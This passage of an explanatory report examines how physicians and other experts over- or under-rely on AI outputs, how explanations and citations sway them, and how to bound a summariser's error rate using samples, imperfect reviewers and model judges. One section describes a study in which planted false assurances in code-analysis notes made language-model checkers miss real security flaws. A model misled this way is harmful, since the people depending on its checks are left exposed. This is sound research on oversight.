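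In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, experts moved across the 25 percent line to the AI's side. Of these changes, 38 turned a right answer wrong and 29 did the reverse. Yet the experts' average distance from the true figure fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it. An estimate can move much closer to the true figure and still end up on the wrong side of the line, as when an expert goes from 5 to 27 percent and the truth is 24.

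Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7 percent of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right. We therefore can't compare it with the 35 percent of correct answers that physicians gave up when CORA was wrong. As a share of all decisions, the CORA figure is 17 of 736, or about 2 percent. Some of the pathologists' 38 cases may also have had nothing to do with the AI, because people who estimate the same image twice rarely give the same number, and no group repeated the task without the AI.

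It was reasonable for experts to give the AI's estimates some weight. Someone who receives advice from an independent and equally good adviser should move about halfway towards it, and people usually move only about 30 percent of the way. But the experts also moved towards the AI's estimates when they were poor. They moved less in those cases, so they had some sense of the estimates' quality.

Time pressure increased the weight experts gave the AI from 0.41 to 0.48. Experts wrongly crossed the line in 19 cases both with and without time pressure, but the average error in those cases was larger under time pressure, at 28 points instead of 19. More experienced experts relied on the AI somewhat less.

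### Reading the model's reasoning

One response to wrong advice is to show experts how the model reached it. Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, showed three physicians the reasoning traces of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text a model produces before its answer. One version of o3 could use tools such as a literature search, image analysis and clinical calculators, and its trace included their results. The other version had these tools switched off.

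The physicians reviewed 315 cases with medical images and preferred the tool-using version's trace in 265. In 119 of those, they preferred it mainly because the model had searched for and cited literature or guidelines. But the tool-using version answered only 110 of the 315 cases correctly, so at least 155 of the 265 preferred traces led to a wrong answer, even though the physicians could have rejected both traces.

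The physicians then ranked the answers of both versions and of an older model, GPT-4o, by how willing they would be to adopt each one. They ranked the tool-using version first in 105 of the 110 cases where it was right, and in 49 of the 205 where it was wrong. Yan and colleagues count those 49 cases as over-reliance, which is too harsh because the physicians had to rank one answer first even if all three were wrong, and none of them treated a patient based on a ranking.

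The ranking also distorts the comparison between the two versions. Physicians ranked the version without tools first in just under half of the cases where it was right, and Yan and colleagues count the other cases as aversion to correct advice. But when both versions were right, only one could be ranked first, so some of this apparent aversion results from the scoring.

Physicians made better use of visibly bad reasoning. They rejected 50 of the tool-using version's traces, most often because the model reasoned in circles or misapplied the evidence it had found, and they ranked 45 of those 50 answers last. As with CORA's citations, they acted firmly when the support looked poor, but support that looked good was much less informative.

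### Explanations as evidence and as persuasion

An explanation gives a physician a reason to believe an output only if the model is more likely to produce such an explanation when the output is right than when it is wrong. The strength of this evidence is a ratio:

P(convincing explanation | output right) / P(convincing explanation | output wrong)

If the ratio is 1, the explanation should not change her confidence in the output, however good it sounds. If her confidence rises anyway, the explanation has persuaded her without giving her any evidence.

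We can estimate the ratio for CORA's citations from 192 questions that three physicians each rated. CORA answered about 168 of them correctly. A majority of the physicians saw at least one supportive citation for about 143 of the correct answers (85 percent) and 11 of the 24 wrong ones (46 percent), so the ratio is about 1.9. If a physician thought that she and CORA were equally likely to be right, a supportive citation should raise her confidence in CORA from 50 to about 65 percent. The absence of one is stronger evidence. It was about 3.6 times as common for wrong answers as for right ones, so it should lower her confidence from 50 to about 22 percent. These estimates depend on only 24 wrong answers, but they fit the experience of the physicians, who did better when they distrusted unsupported answers than when they trusted supported ones.

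Good explanations can help experts. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9 percent accuracy when they saw only an AI's predictions and 82.7 percent when they also saw its explanations. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did not change.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the harm. It also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

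Knowing how models work does not reliably protect experts from accepting wrong outputs. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) cites a study by Kaur and colleagues from the same year. In that study, data scientists often misused interpretability tools, which are meant to show how a model reached its output, and trusted the results too much. The paper also cites an experiment suggesting that showing people a model's workings can make it harder for them to correct its mistakes.

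*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) traces such problems to explanations that nobody has tried to prove wrong. Its main example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. A map that highlights a cat's ears makes it seem that the model recognises cats by their ears. But when researchers reset a model's parameters, erasing everything it had learned, many saliency methods produced nearly the same map as before. A program that only traces the edges in an image also produced similar maps. People naturally look at edges, so the maps seemed sensible to them whether or not they reflected the model.

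Ferrario and Loi's dermatologist overruled a model because his map placed the parts of the image that influenced it far from the lesion. If the map came from one of these methods, he would have had no good reason to overrule the model. Persuasive explanations can produce unwarranted distrust as well as unwarranted trust.

Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to state in advance what result would show that an explanation is wrong, and to look for that result. They also want controlled experiments on whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. In one such experiment they cite, saliency maps did not help people predict a model's answers to questions about images.

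Citations can be tested in a similar way. Chanda and colleagues mention research in which citations raised people's trust in a language model's answers even when the citations were chosen at random. The participants were not experts, and the study measured their reported trust. To test physicians, Chanda and colleagues propose pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or merely share their topic, or with no passage. A hospital could do this on a small scale with its summariser, comparing how often its physicians accept a false statement with an irrelevant link and with no link. Equal rates would mean that the links were at least doing no harm, while a higher rate with the link would mean that physicians were being persuaded by links that gave them no relevant information.

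### Answering before seeing the model's answer

If a model's answer influences experts' judgement, they could form their own judgement first. Designs that require this are a form of cognitive forcing, and *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites work by Buçinca and colleagues showing that these designs reduce over-reliance. In more recent skin experiments by Xu and colleagues, people deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before making their own. Even physicians did this, and the effect was particularly strong when the recommendation came with an explanation from a language model.

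Experts who answer before seeing the model's answer can still be misled, however. Every physician in the CORA study answered first, but they gave up about a third of their correct answers when CORA was wrong. Seeing the model's answer first can also help. *AI Consilium* reports a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

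People can also become too attached to an answer once they have committed to it. The teachers who scored videos before seeing an AI system's scores seldom revised their own. This protected them from planted errors but would also have kept them from learning from sound scores. The same reluctance may partly explain why physicians kept 61 wrong answers when CORA was right.

Committing first also does not help with errors that the expert and the model share, and may make them worse. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a study in which AI estimates reinforced pathologists' wrong estimates when the two matched, an effect called false confirmation. In the CORA study, physicians and CORA were both wrong at first in 44 decisions, and none of those ended with a right answer.

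Agreement between an expert and a model is strong evidence only if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose a physician and a model each get 10 percent of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 81 percent of the questions and both are wrong on 1 percent, so an answer they agree on is wrong about 1 time in 80. If they share half of their mistakes, perhaps because both rely on the same outdated note, both are wrong on 5 percent, and an answer they agree on is wrong about 1 time in 18. A physician who treats every agreement as independent confirmation will be too confident.

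The main drawback for a hospital is the time this takes. Before committing to a judgement about a patient's history, a physician would have to read the record, which is the work the summariser was supposed to save. She could instead commit on one important point, such as drug allergies. If she asks the patient about them and writes down the reply before opening the summary, she has an answer that doesn't depend on the model or the notes it was given. If the summary differs from the reply, she should look up the allergy in the record before deciding which to believe. Chanda and colleagues similarly suggest testing systems that require an explicit check before a physician revises her answer. Asking the patient doesn't help if the patient is unconscious or has forgotten the reaction.

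### Outputs that are cheap to verify

People rely too much on wrong outputs partly because checking them is hard work. Liu and Gao cite a finding by Vasconcelos and colleagues that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make verifying an output easier than doing the task alone. A sudoku, for example, may take half an hour to solve, but anyone can confirm in a minute or two that no number repeats in a row, column or box of the completed grid.

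Some parts of a medical summary are easier to verify than others. If the summary gives a dose and links to the prescription, a physician can verify the dose in seconds, but she can't confirm that quickly that nothing was left out. CORA's answers were also harder to verify than they looked. Highlighted passages quickly showed that a source discussed the right disease, but judging whether the answer was correct took much the same knowledge as answering the question.

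The hospital should therefore make it easy to check the claim itself as well as its source. For "no known drug allergies", the screen could list every mention of an allergy or drug reaction in the record, with dates. The physician would then see the 2019 and 2022 notes together. Such a list costs money to build and maintain, and it could be incomplete. Amoxicillin is a type of penicillin, so if the search missed "rash after amoxicillin", she would have a second false reassurance.

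Using a language model to check the claim brings a similar risk, because language models also defer to what they read. Liu and Gao tested 11 configurations of models from four companies on pairs of computer functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired. Each model received notes that seemed to come from a code-analysis program. Some notes contained a false assurance that a missing safety check was present, and others a false warning that an existing check was missing. The models missed up to 19 percentage points more of the real flaws with false assurances than with true notes about the same operations. False warnings never significantly reduced accuracy, and often raised it, because the models searched for the supposedly missing check and found it.

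Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Having a model verify each note against the code in a separate step, and then showing it which notes had failed, worked better. When the notes contained false assurances, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, but that gain could have been due to chance. The separate step requires more requests to the model for every function.

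If models check summaries as the physician did, a model given both the summary and the record may also accept "no known drug allergies". The hospital could instead ask the model to list the allergies from the record alone, then have an ordinary program compare that list with the summary's. The hospital should test this process with false reassurances as well as wrong details, since "no known drug allergies" gives neither a physician nor a model a reason to look further.

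## How many outputs must be checked before a reliability claim is supported?

The hospital's physicians can check only some of the summaries. Suppose the vendor claims that fewer than 1 percent of summaries omit a drug allergy, and the physicians compare a random sample with the full records and find no omissions. Whether this supports the claim depends on the size of the sample, how many omissions the physicians would have noticed, and how the hospital chose the summaries.

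### When the sample contains no errors

Start with physicians who notice every error. If the model's true error rate is p, a random summary is free of errors with probability 1 − p, and n random summaries are all free of errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on p is the rate at which such a clean sample would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This gives

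p ≈ 3/n

If none of the 300 summaries in a sample is wrong, the sample supports the claim that under 1 percent of all the summaries are wrong. If the true rate were 1 percent or more, a sample of 300 would contain no errors at most one time in 20. The 1 percent limit is 3 divided by the sample size. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this formula to surgeons for samples of more than 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. A surgeon who has done an operation 50 times without an adverse event can rule out only a risk above about 6 percent.

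The bound is much weaker for any small group within the sample. Suppose only 10 of the 300 summaries concern patients with rare diseases. The formula 3/n is too rough for a sample of ten, but the exact equation gives 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 percent. The same clean sample therefore supports a bound of 1 percent for patients in general but only 26 percent for those with rare diseases, which is an example of the reference-class problem. To support 1 percent for them too, the hospital would need about 300 of their summaries. If one patient in 30 has a rare disease, a general random sample would need about 9,000 patients to include that many, so the hospital should draw a separate random sample from the rare-disease patients.

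A few errors do not ruin the claim, but they raise the number of summaries needed.

| Errors found | Random summaries needed to support "under 1 percent wrong" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

A good model can easily fail a test on a small sample. If the summariser is wrong 0.5 percent of the time, a hospital that checks 300 summaries and rejects the model after any error would pass it only 22 percent of the time, even though the model meets the claim. If the hospital checked 773 summaries and allowed up to three errors, the same model would pass 46 percent of the time.

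Published trials are often smaller than this. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System* evaluates 60 heart-scan reports that a language model rewrote for patients. Reviewers found one hallucination, a mistaken inference that the patient needed a pacemaker. The observed rate is 1.7 percent, but the upper bound on the true rate is about 7.7 percent. The paper cautions that the result does not establish safety in routine use.

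Some statisticians object to relying on such bounds at all. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that a 95 percent upper bound, chosen to be conservative, can backfire when used in a later decision. Suppose the hospital is deciding whether physicians should always open the full record of a patient with a rare disease. If it uses 26 percent as the error rate, it will greatly overestimate the value of the extra reading.

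The hospital can instead combine the sample with what it already believes. Suppose its experience with similar models is worth 100 earlier summaries with two errors. Ten clean summaries would then make its best estimate of the error rate 2/110, or 1.8 percent. But this estimate depends heavily on the starting belief. Two standard ways of representing ignorance give 8.3 and 4.5 percent for the same ten summaries. A vendor and a hospital would probably start from different beliefs, so the bound seems better for testing a vendor's claim, and the combined estimate for the hospital's own decisions.

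Adding bounds together also makes them too pessimistic, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose the hospital checks 300 summaries for missing allergies, another 300 for wrong doses and another 300 for wrong diagnoses, and finds no errors. Adding the three 1 percent bounds gives 3 percent. But if the three error rates totaled more than 1 percent, all three samples would be clean less than one time in 20, so the data support a bound of 1 percent on the total.

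### When inspectors miss errors

Real physicians do not notice every error. The raters whom Dong and colleagues tested caught 44 percent of planted errors. Suppose the hospital's physicians do equally well, and that a careful second look at the record settles every false alarm. The hospital then counts an error only when a summary is wrong and the physician notices, which happens with probability 0.44p. Finding none in 300 summaries supports

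0.44p < 1%, so p < 1% / 0.44 ≈ 2.3%

To support "under 1 percent", the physicians would have to check about 680 summaries and find nothing.

The detection rate is an estimate. If it came from physicians who caught 44 of 100 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 34 percent, which would raise the bound from 2.3 to 2.9 percent. If the model's own errors are harder to see than the planted ones, the bound is higher still.

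Without a second look, some of the flagged summaries are false alarms. Let d be the detection rate, a the false-alarm rate and f the share of summaries that physicians flag. They flag a share d of the wrong summaries and a share a of the right ones:

f = d·p + a·(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (f − a) / (d − a)

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. If the hospital's physicians catch 44 percent of faulty summaries and wrongly flag 10 percent of sound ones, the same false-alarm rate as Dong's raters, and they flag 36 of 300 summaries (12 percent), the estimated error rate is (0.12 − 0.10) / (0.44 − 0.10), or 5.9 percent. With these inspectors, the flagged share is higher than the true error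 rate when that rate is below about 15 percent, and lower when it is above.

The correction roughly triples the uncertainty because it divides by 0.34. Chance alone could move the flagged share by about 3.7 points either way, so the corrected rate has a margin of about 11 points. The hospital would know only that the error rate is between zero and 17 percent, and even this assumes that it knows d and a exactly.

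Rechecking the flagged summaries is a much more efficient use of the physicians' time. Suppose they compare each of the 36 with the full record and confirm eight errors. Eight in 300 is 2.7 percent, and dividing by 0.44 gives 6.1 percent. The estimate hardly changes, but rereading 36 records shrinks its margin of error to about 4 points.

Rechecking flagged outputs can remove many of the flags. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an automatic verifier flagged 606 statements in answers about heart disease. An audit confirmed 284 as hallucinations and found that 235 were the verifier's mistakes. The other 87 reflected differences between sources or between versions of the guidelines. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) describes another source of false alarms. A checker that flags every statement missing from the source text will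 also flag sound medical inferences, so it greatly overstates how often clinical notes contain hallucinations.

When the difference between d and a is small or poorly measured, the correction can produce impossible values. If physicians flagged only 8 percent of the summaries, the formula would give an error rate of −5.9 percent. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that three of the four corrected rates for a film catalogue were below zero, where one of the inputs was based on only three labelled examples. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting d − a (Youden's index) before trusting any corrected figure.

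If an inspector flags no defects, the formula has nothing to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with an automated transaction agent in which a model judge found no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23. An upper bound would still have made sense if the judge's detection rate had held for that batch, but it had not, and only the human review could show this.

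### How much one acceptance tells the physician

A physician on the ward has one summary, which she has read and accepted. How likely it is to be wrong depends on how often the model errs as well as on how well she checks. Suppose 20 percent of the model's summaries contain an error, and she has the same 44 percent detection rate and 10 percent false-alarm rate. Out of 1,000 summaries:

- 200 are wrong. She rejects 88 of them and accepts 112.
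- 800 are right. She rejects 80 of them and accepts 720.

She accepts 832 in all, of which 112 are wrong, so the chance of an error in a summary she accepts is 112/832, or about 13.5 percent. In general,

P(wrong | accepted) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

If the model errs 5 percent of the time, she accepts 28 wrong summaries and 855 right ones, so the chance that an accepted summary is wrong is 28/883, or about 3.2 percent. Her checking removes about a third of the risk in each case. An unchecked summary from the better model is still much less likely to be wrong than a checked one from the worse model.

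Her rejections are more informative than her acceptances, but they too depend on the model. With the worse model, 88 of the 168 summaries she rejected are wrong, or 52 percent. With the better model, 22 of 117 are wrong, or 19 percent, so if she discarded every summary she rejected, about four in five of them would be sound.

A second physician helps if the two miss different errors. If their verdicts are independent and both accept, the risk with the worse model falls from 13.5 to 8.8 percent. But some errors are hard for everyone, like the one about meiosis that all 12 of Dong's raters accepted. Suppose 40 percent of errors are easy and each physician catches 95 percent of them, while the rest are hard and each catches 10 percent. Each physician still catches 44 percent of all errors, but an error the first misses is almost certainly a hard one. The second will probably miss it too, so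 the risk when both accept falls only to 13.1 percent.

Adding inspectors also adds false alarms. With the better model, four independent physicians would all have to accept a summary to bring the risk below 1 percent. About a third of the sound summaries would be rejected by at least one of the four.

### Random samples and directed searches

All these calculations require a random sample. If physicians choose the records themselves, the share of errors they find depends on their choices. Suppose they try to make the summariser omit an allergy and succeed with 12 of 40 records. This shows that the model can omit allergies, and the vendor can use the 12 records to look for the cause. But the 30 percent does not estimate how often omissions happen on the ward. Likewise, 40 summaries without an omission would not show that omissions are rare if the vendor had picked the records for a demonstration.

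A directed search is a better way to find a rare fault than a random sample. If the model fails on one record in 5,000, a random sample of 300 has only a 6 percent chance of including such a record. A pharmacist who suspects that scanned letters cause trouble might find one of these failures within an hour. The search for duplicates among generated X-rays is similar, since a program picks out the most suspicious pairs. A directed search that finds no fault is harder to interpret, because the searchers may just have looked in the wrong places.

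Searches can also suggest patterns that are not real. If the hospital compares error rates on 50 properties of its records, such as length or the patient's age, two or three will probably look significant even if none matters. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, 2026) addresses this by using decoys to set a threshold, then requiring the pattern to appear again in examples kept out of the search. The method rarely confirmed a pattern when errors were only 5 to 15 percentage points more common in one group, so an unconfirmed suspicion about scanned letters could still be correct. The hospital could test that suspicion on a fresh random sample of patients with scanned letters.

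The outputs that experts check are sometimes not a random sample. *MedAgentBrief* describes a ten-week pilot in which a system wrote 384 summaries of hospital stays. Physicians used 219 of them in their own discharge summaries. They gave feedback on 100, and rated none as likely to cause severe harm. If the 100 were a random sample, this would support the claim that under 3 percent of all the summaries were likely to cause severe harm. But the physicians gave feedback on 40 percent of the summaries they used and only 7 percent of those they did not use, and the unused summaries could well have been the worst. Only 12 unused summaries received feedback. Even if the physicians chose those 12 at random, the results would support only a rate under 22 percent for the unused summaries.

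*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) avoided this problem by selecting 100 stays at random. The stays all lasted three to six days, so the results provide little evidence about much longer ones, such as a two-month stay.

The hospital must also consider how many different records the summaries come from. Suppose it produces 30 summaries from each of 10 records and finds no errors. If the record mostly determines whether the model fails, this is closer to a sample of 10 than of 300, and the bound is nearer 26 percent than 1 percent. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports this kind of clustering in unsafe answers. In its tests, 81.7 percent of prompt-model combinations produced no unsafe answer in three attempts, while a small number accounted for most of the failures.

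Deciding when to stop based on the results also weakens the inference. Suppose the hospital plans to check 299 summaries, finds one error, continues to 473, finds another, and continues again. If it stops as soon as the results match any row of the earlier table, a model that is wrong 1 percent of the time will pass in about 11 percent of trials, more than twice the intended 5 percent. The hospital should set the number of summaries and the number of permitted errors before it starts. If it wants to look at the results along the way, it needs a stricter limit each time.

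Even a perfect sample describes only the model and the patients it came from. Suppose the summariser errs on 1 percent of short records and 8 percent of long ones. If a tenth of the records are long, the overall error rate is 1.7 percent. If the geriatric ward then starts using it and half the records are long, the rate rises to 4.5 percent with no change to the model. After an update, the old sample is informative about the new version only to the extent that the two versions behave alike, and the hospital cannot know whether they do without checking new summaries.

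### Combining expert and model labels

A model judge could grade every summary cheaply, but its raw error count may be badly wrong. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026), three leading models graded the same answers to diagnostic cases with the same marking scheme. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an average score of 74 percent, the same as physicians, while GPT-5 gave 59 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 gave 57 percent. On another set of cases, Gemini's average was 11 points below the physicians', so the hospital could not just pick Gemini and trust its scores.

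Prediction-powered inference is a way to use many judge labels and a few expert labels together. Suppose a judge finds errors in 6 percent of 10,000 summaries. A physician and the judge both grade another 300 random summaries from the same source, and the judge finds errors in 5 percent and the physician in 9 percent. The judge was 4 points too low on the shared summaries, so the hospital adds 4 points to its overall figure:

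estimate = 6% + (9% − 5%) = 10%

We can also start from the physician's figure of 9 percent. The judge found a slightly lower error rate in the shared summaries than in the 10,000, which suggests that the shared ones were a little better than usual, so we raise the estimate by one percentage point.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is right on average however poor the judge is. A poor judge only makes it less precise. The variance of the estimate is

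J(1 − J)/N + s²/m

where J is the share the judge flags among the N summaries it grades alone, m is the number of shared summaries, and s² measures how much the difference between the two verdicts varies from one summary to the next. Because N is large, the second term matters most. Suppose the physician and the judge agree on 12 of the errors in the shared summaries, the physician finds 15 that the judge misses, and the judge flags three that the physician accepts. The estimate of 10 percent then has a margin of about 2.8 points. The physician's 300 labels alone would have given 9 percent with a margin of about 3.2 points, so 10,000 judge labels have bought only a modest improvement.

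*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) gives a rule for how many expert labels a judge can save. When the judge's labels are weighted optimally and far outnumber the expert's, the fraction saved is about the square of the correlation between the judge's labels and the expert's. In the hospital's example, the correlation is about 0.57 and its square about 0.32, so about 200 expert labels combined with the judge's would give as precise an estimate as 300 expert labels alone. Gao and colleagues tested the method by comparing pairs of translation systems on six collections of machine translations. A judge that tends to disagree with people can save labels too, because the method corrects for the direction of its errors.

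*LUCID* (2026) uses the method to assess whether steps in a model's reasoning are sound. *Demystifying Prediction-Powered Inference* describes a use close to the hospital's, in which researchers estimate how common a disease is by combining predictions for a whole group of patients with expert review of a few charts. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) applies a version of it to 39,716 comparisons between chatbot answers. GPT-5.2's judgements matched people's preferences 68 percent of the time. If people and GPT-5.2 each favoured the answer shown first about half the time, the correlation between their choices would be about 0.37. By Gao and colleagues' rule, using such a judge would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 13 percent.

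The shared summaries must be a random sample of the summaries the estimate covers. If physicians checked only the summaries the judge had flagged, they would never see the errors it had missed. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work of this kind also assumes that earlier results do not affect which outputs people label next. It develops a method for ranking models when earlier results do affect that choice.

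Lee and colleagues show that the prediction-powered estimate can be biased if the shared summaries differ from the rest. If the shared summaries all came from a ward with few errors, for example, the judge would have few errors to miss, so the correction would be too small for the whole hospital. The Rogan–Gladen formula avoids this bias if the judge's detection and false-alarm rates are the same on every ward. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on a similar assumption when it uses 164 pairs of review comments with known labels to correct a model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs.

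Fiedler shows that the assumption can fail badly. Two judges marked biology answers from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. For the judge Mistral Large, d − a was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from the wrong ones. One comparison applied a single model's correction to both models and, with high confidence, ranked the wrong one as more accurate. A hospital comparing two summarisers should therefore have physicians label some summaries from each.

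### When the expert labels are wrong

Prediction-powered inference uses the expert's labels to correct the judge's, so any bias in the expert's labels carries over to the estimate. Suppose the physician who found errors in 9 percent of the shared summaries raises no false alarms but catches only 44 percent of errors. The hospital's figure of 10 percent then estimates how often she would have found errors across all the summaries, and the true error rate is about 10/0.44, or 23 percent. More judge labels would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

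*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) simulated two human coders whose errors tended to fall on the same difficult items. Chew and Williams treated the majority label as the truth and estimated how common a feature was. The estimates were nearly right on average, but the 95 percent intervals were too narrow. They contained the true figure 82 percent of the time in an easy scenario, 57 percent in a realistic one and 43 percent in a hard one. When they instead estimated how the feature varied with another characteristic, using the majority label produced large biases and the intervals never contained the true value.

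Their remedy is to have a more reliable expert make the final judgment on a random part of the sample. At the hospital, the judge could grade 10,000 summaries, two physicians could each check 1,000 of them, and a panel with plenty of time could compare 250 of those with the full records. The panel can look mainly at summaries on which the physicians disagree, as long as the hospital records each summary's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. It must also look at some on which they agree, because both physicians may have missed the same error. With this remedy, the intervals in the simulations again contained the true value about 95 percent of the time.

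The panel's own errors remain, and a model trained to imitate physicians may learn their errors too. Buckley and colleagues trained a small judge model on a few physician-scored cases for each task. On three of five tasks, it agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. It gave top marks to one borderline diagnosis, and the researchers suggested that it might have learned leniency from the physicians.

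*Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) points out that these methods assume an expert can tell from a text which label is true, and that this fails when the text lacks the necessary information. If a record mentions a rash but not whether it followed a dose of amoxicillin, a panel cannot tell whether a summary that lists no allergy is wrong. The hospital should count such summaries separately. If 9 percent of summaries are wrong and another 2 percent cannot be judged from the records, the error rate lies between 9 and 11 percent, and checking more summaries will not narrow that range.

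## What can experts add when the model outperforms them?

The checks described so far ultimately rely on experts who can judge whether a summary is right, such as a panel with plenty of time and the full record. As models improve, these experts may be wrong more often than the model. They may then make the records worse if they overrule the model whenever they disagree with it, but if they always defer to it, their review changes nothing and the hospital still pays for it.

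### How a weaker judge can improve a stronger one

Suppose a model and a physician each decide whether 1,000 patients are allergic to penicillin. The model makes 20 mistakes and the physician, in the time she has, makes 60. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on about 78 patients, and the model is right on about 59 of those. If the physician overruled the model every time they disagreed, the errors would triple from 20 to 60.

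Now suppose the physician overrules the model for only 24 patients, mostly because they told her something that isn't in the record. She is right about 15 of them and wrong about nine. The errors fall from 20 to 14, so the pair does better than the model alone, even though the physician alone makes three times as many mistakes as the model.

For yes-or-no questions, the general rule is

change in accuracy = r(2q − 1)

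where r is the share of the model's answers that she overrules and q is the share of those overrulings that are right. In the example, r is 2.4 percent and q is 62.5 percent, so accuracy rises by 0.6 points. She helps whenever q is above one half. When a question has many possible answers, an overruling can also replace one wrong answer with another, so she helps as long as she corrects more answers than she spoils.

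To add something, an expert needs to know in which disagreements with the model she is likely to be right. Her overall accuracy does not appear in the formula. A physician who has just spoken to the patient often has good reason to think she is right in that case.

An expert should sometimes overrule the model even though she is probably wrong. If the model's output lists no antibiotic allergy and she thinks there is a one in ten chance that it missed one, she can record a suspected allergy until somebody checks. That entry will be wrong nine times in ten, but using a different antibiotic for a day usually does little harm, while a severe allergic reaction can kill.

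### Physicians with AI, without it, and AI alone

Physicians made better decisions about skin disease when they consulted CORA, but they were still less accurate than CORA alone. They were right in 82.6 percent of their decisions with its help, compared with 87.5 percent for CORA alone. When they departed from CORA's answers, they replaced right answers with wrong ones more often than they corrected mistakes.

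This pattern predates current models. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. They reported differences in performance as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23).

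Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with an AI beat either alone when the people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). They illustrate this with two tasks that one research group studied using the same design. People were worse than the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews, and their involvement lowered accuracy from 73 to 69 percent. People were better than the AI at classifying pictures of birds, and the combination reached 90 percent accuracy, well above either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

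Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. Combining people with AI worked better when people created something, such as a text or an image, than when they chose between options, but the gain in creation tasks over whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, could have been due to chance. Although a summary is a created text, a physician who checks one is choosing whether to accept it, so the less encouraging result for choices probably applies to her.

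In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent for physicians with GPT-4 and 74 percent for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

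That last figure needs some care because it comes from only three runs through the cases, with a prompt the researchers had refined, while the physicians wrote their own prompts. The scoring also gave no credit for a finding that a physician knew but did not write down, which favours a model that can fill in every box within seconds. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not measure why physicians failed to benefit from a model that did so well alone. They may have asked it the wrong questions or dismissed good suggestions.

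A second trial had a better result. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* compared 92 physicians on five cases about how to treat a patient. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused the diagnostic cases and scoring from the first trial but changed how 70 physicians worked with the model. The physicians pasted the case into a customised GPT-4, which gave its own analysis and could also produce a table of where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, with criticisms of each diagnosis. One group saw the model's analysis before answering, and the other group answered before seeing it.

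| Task | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| Skin disease questions (CORA) | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Written cases, Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Written cases, Everett and colleagues | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% |

The first three rows give the share of right answers, and the last two give scores on the physicians' written reasoning.

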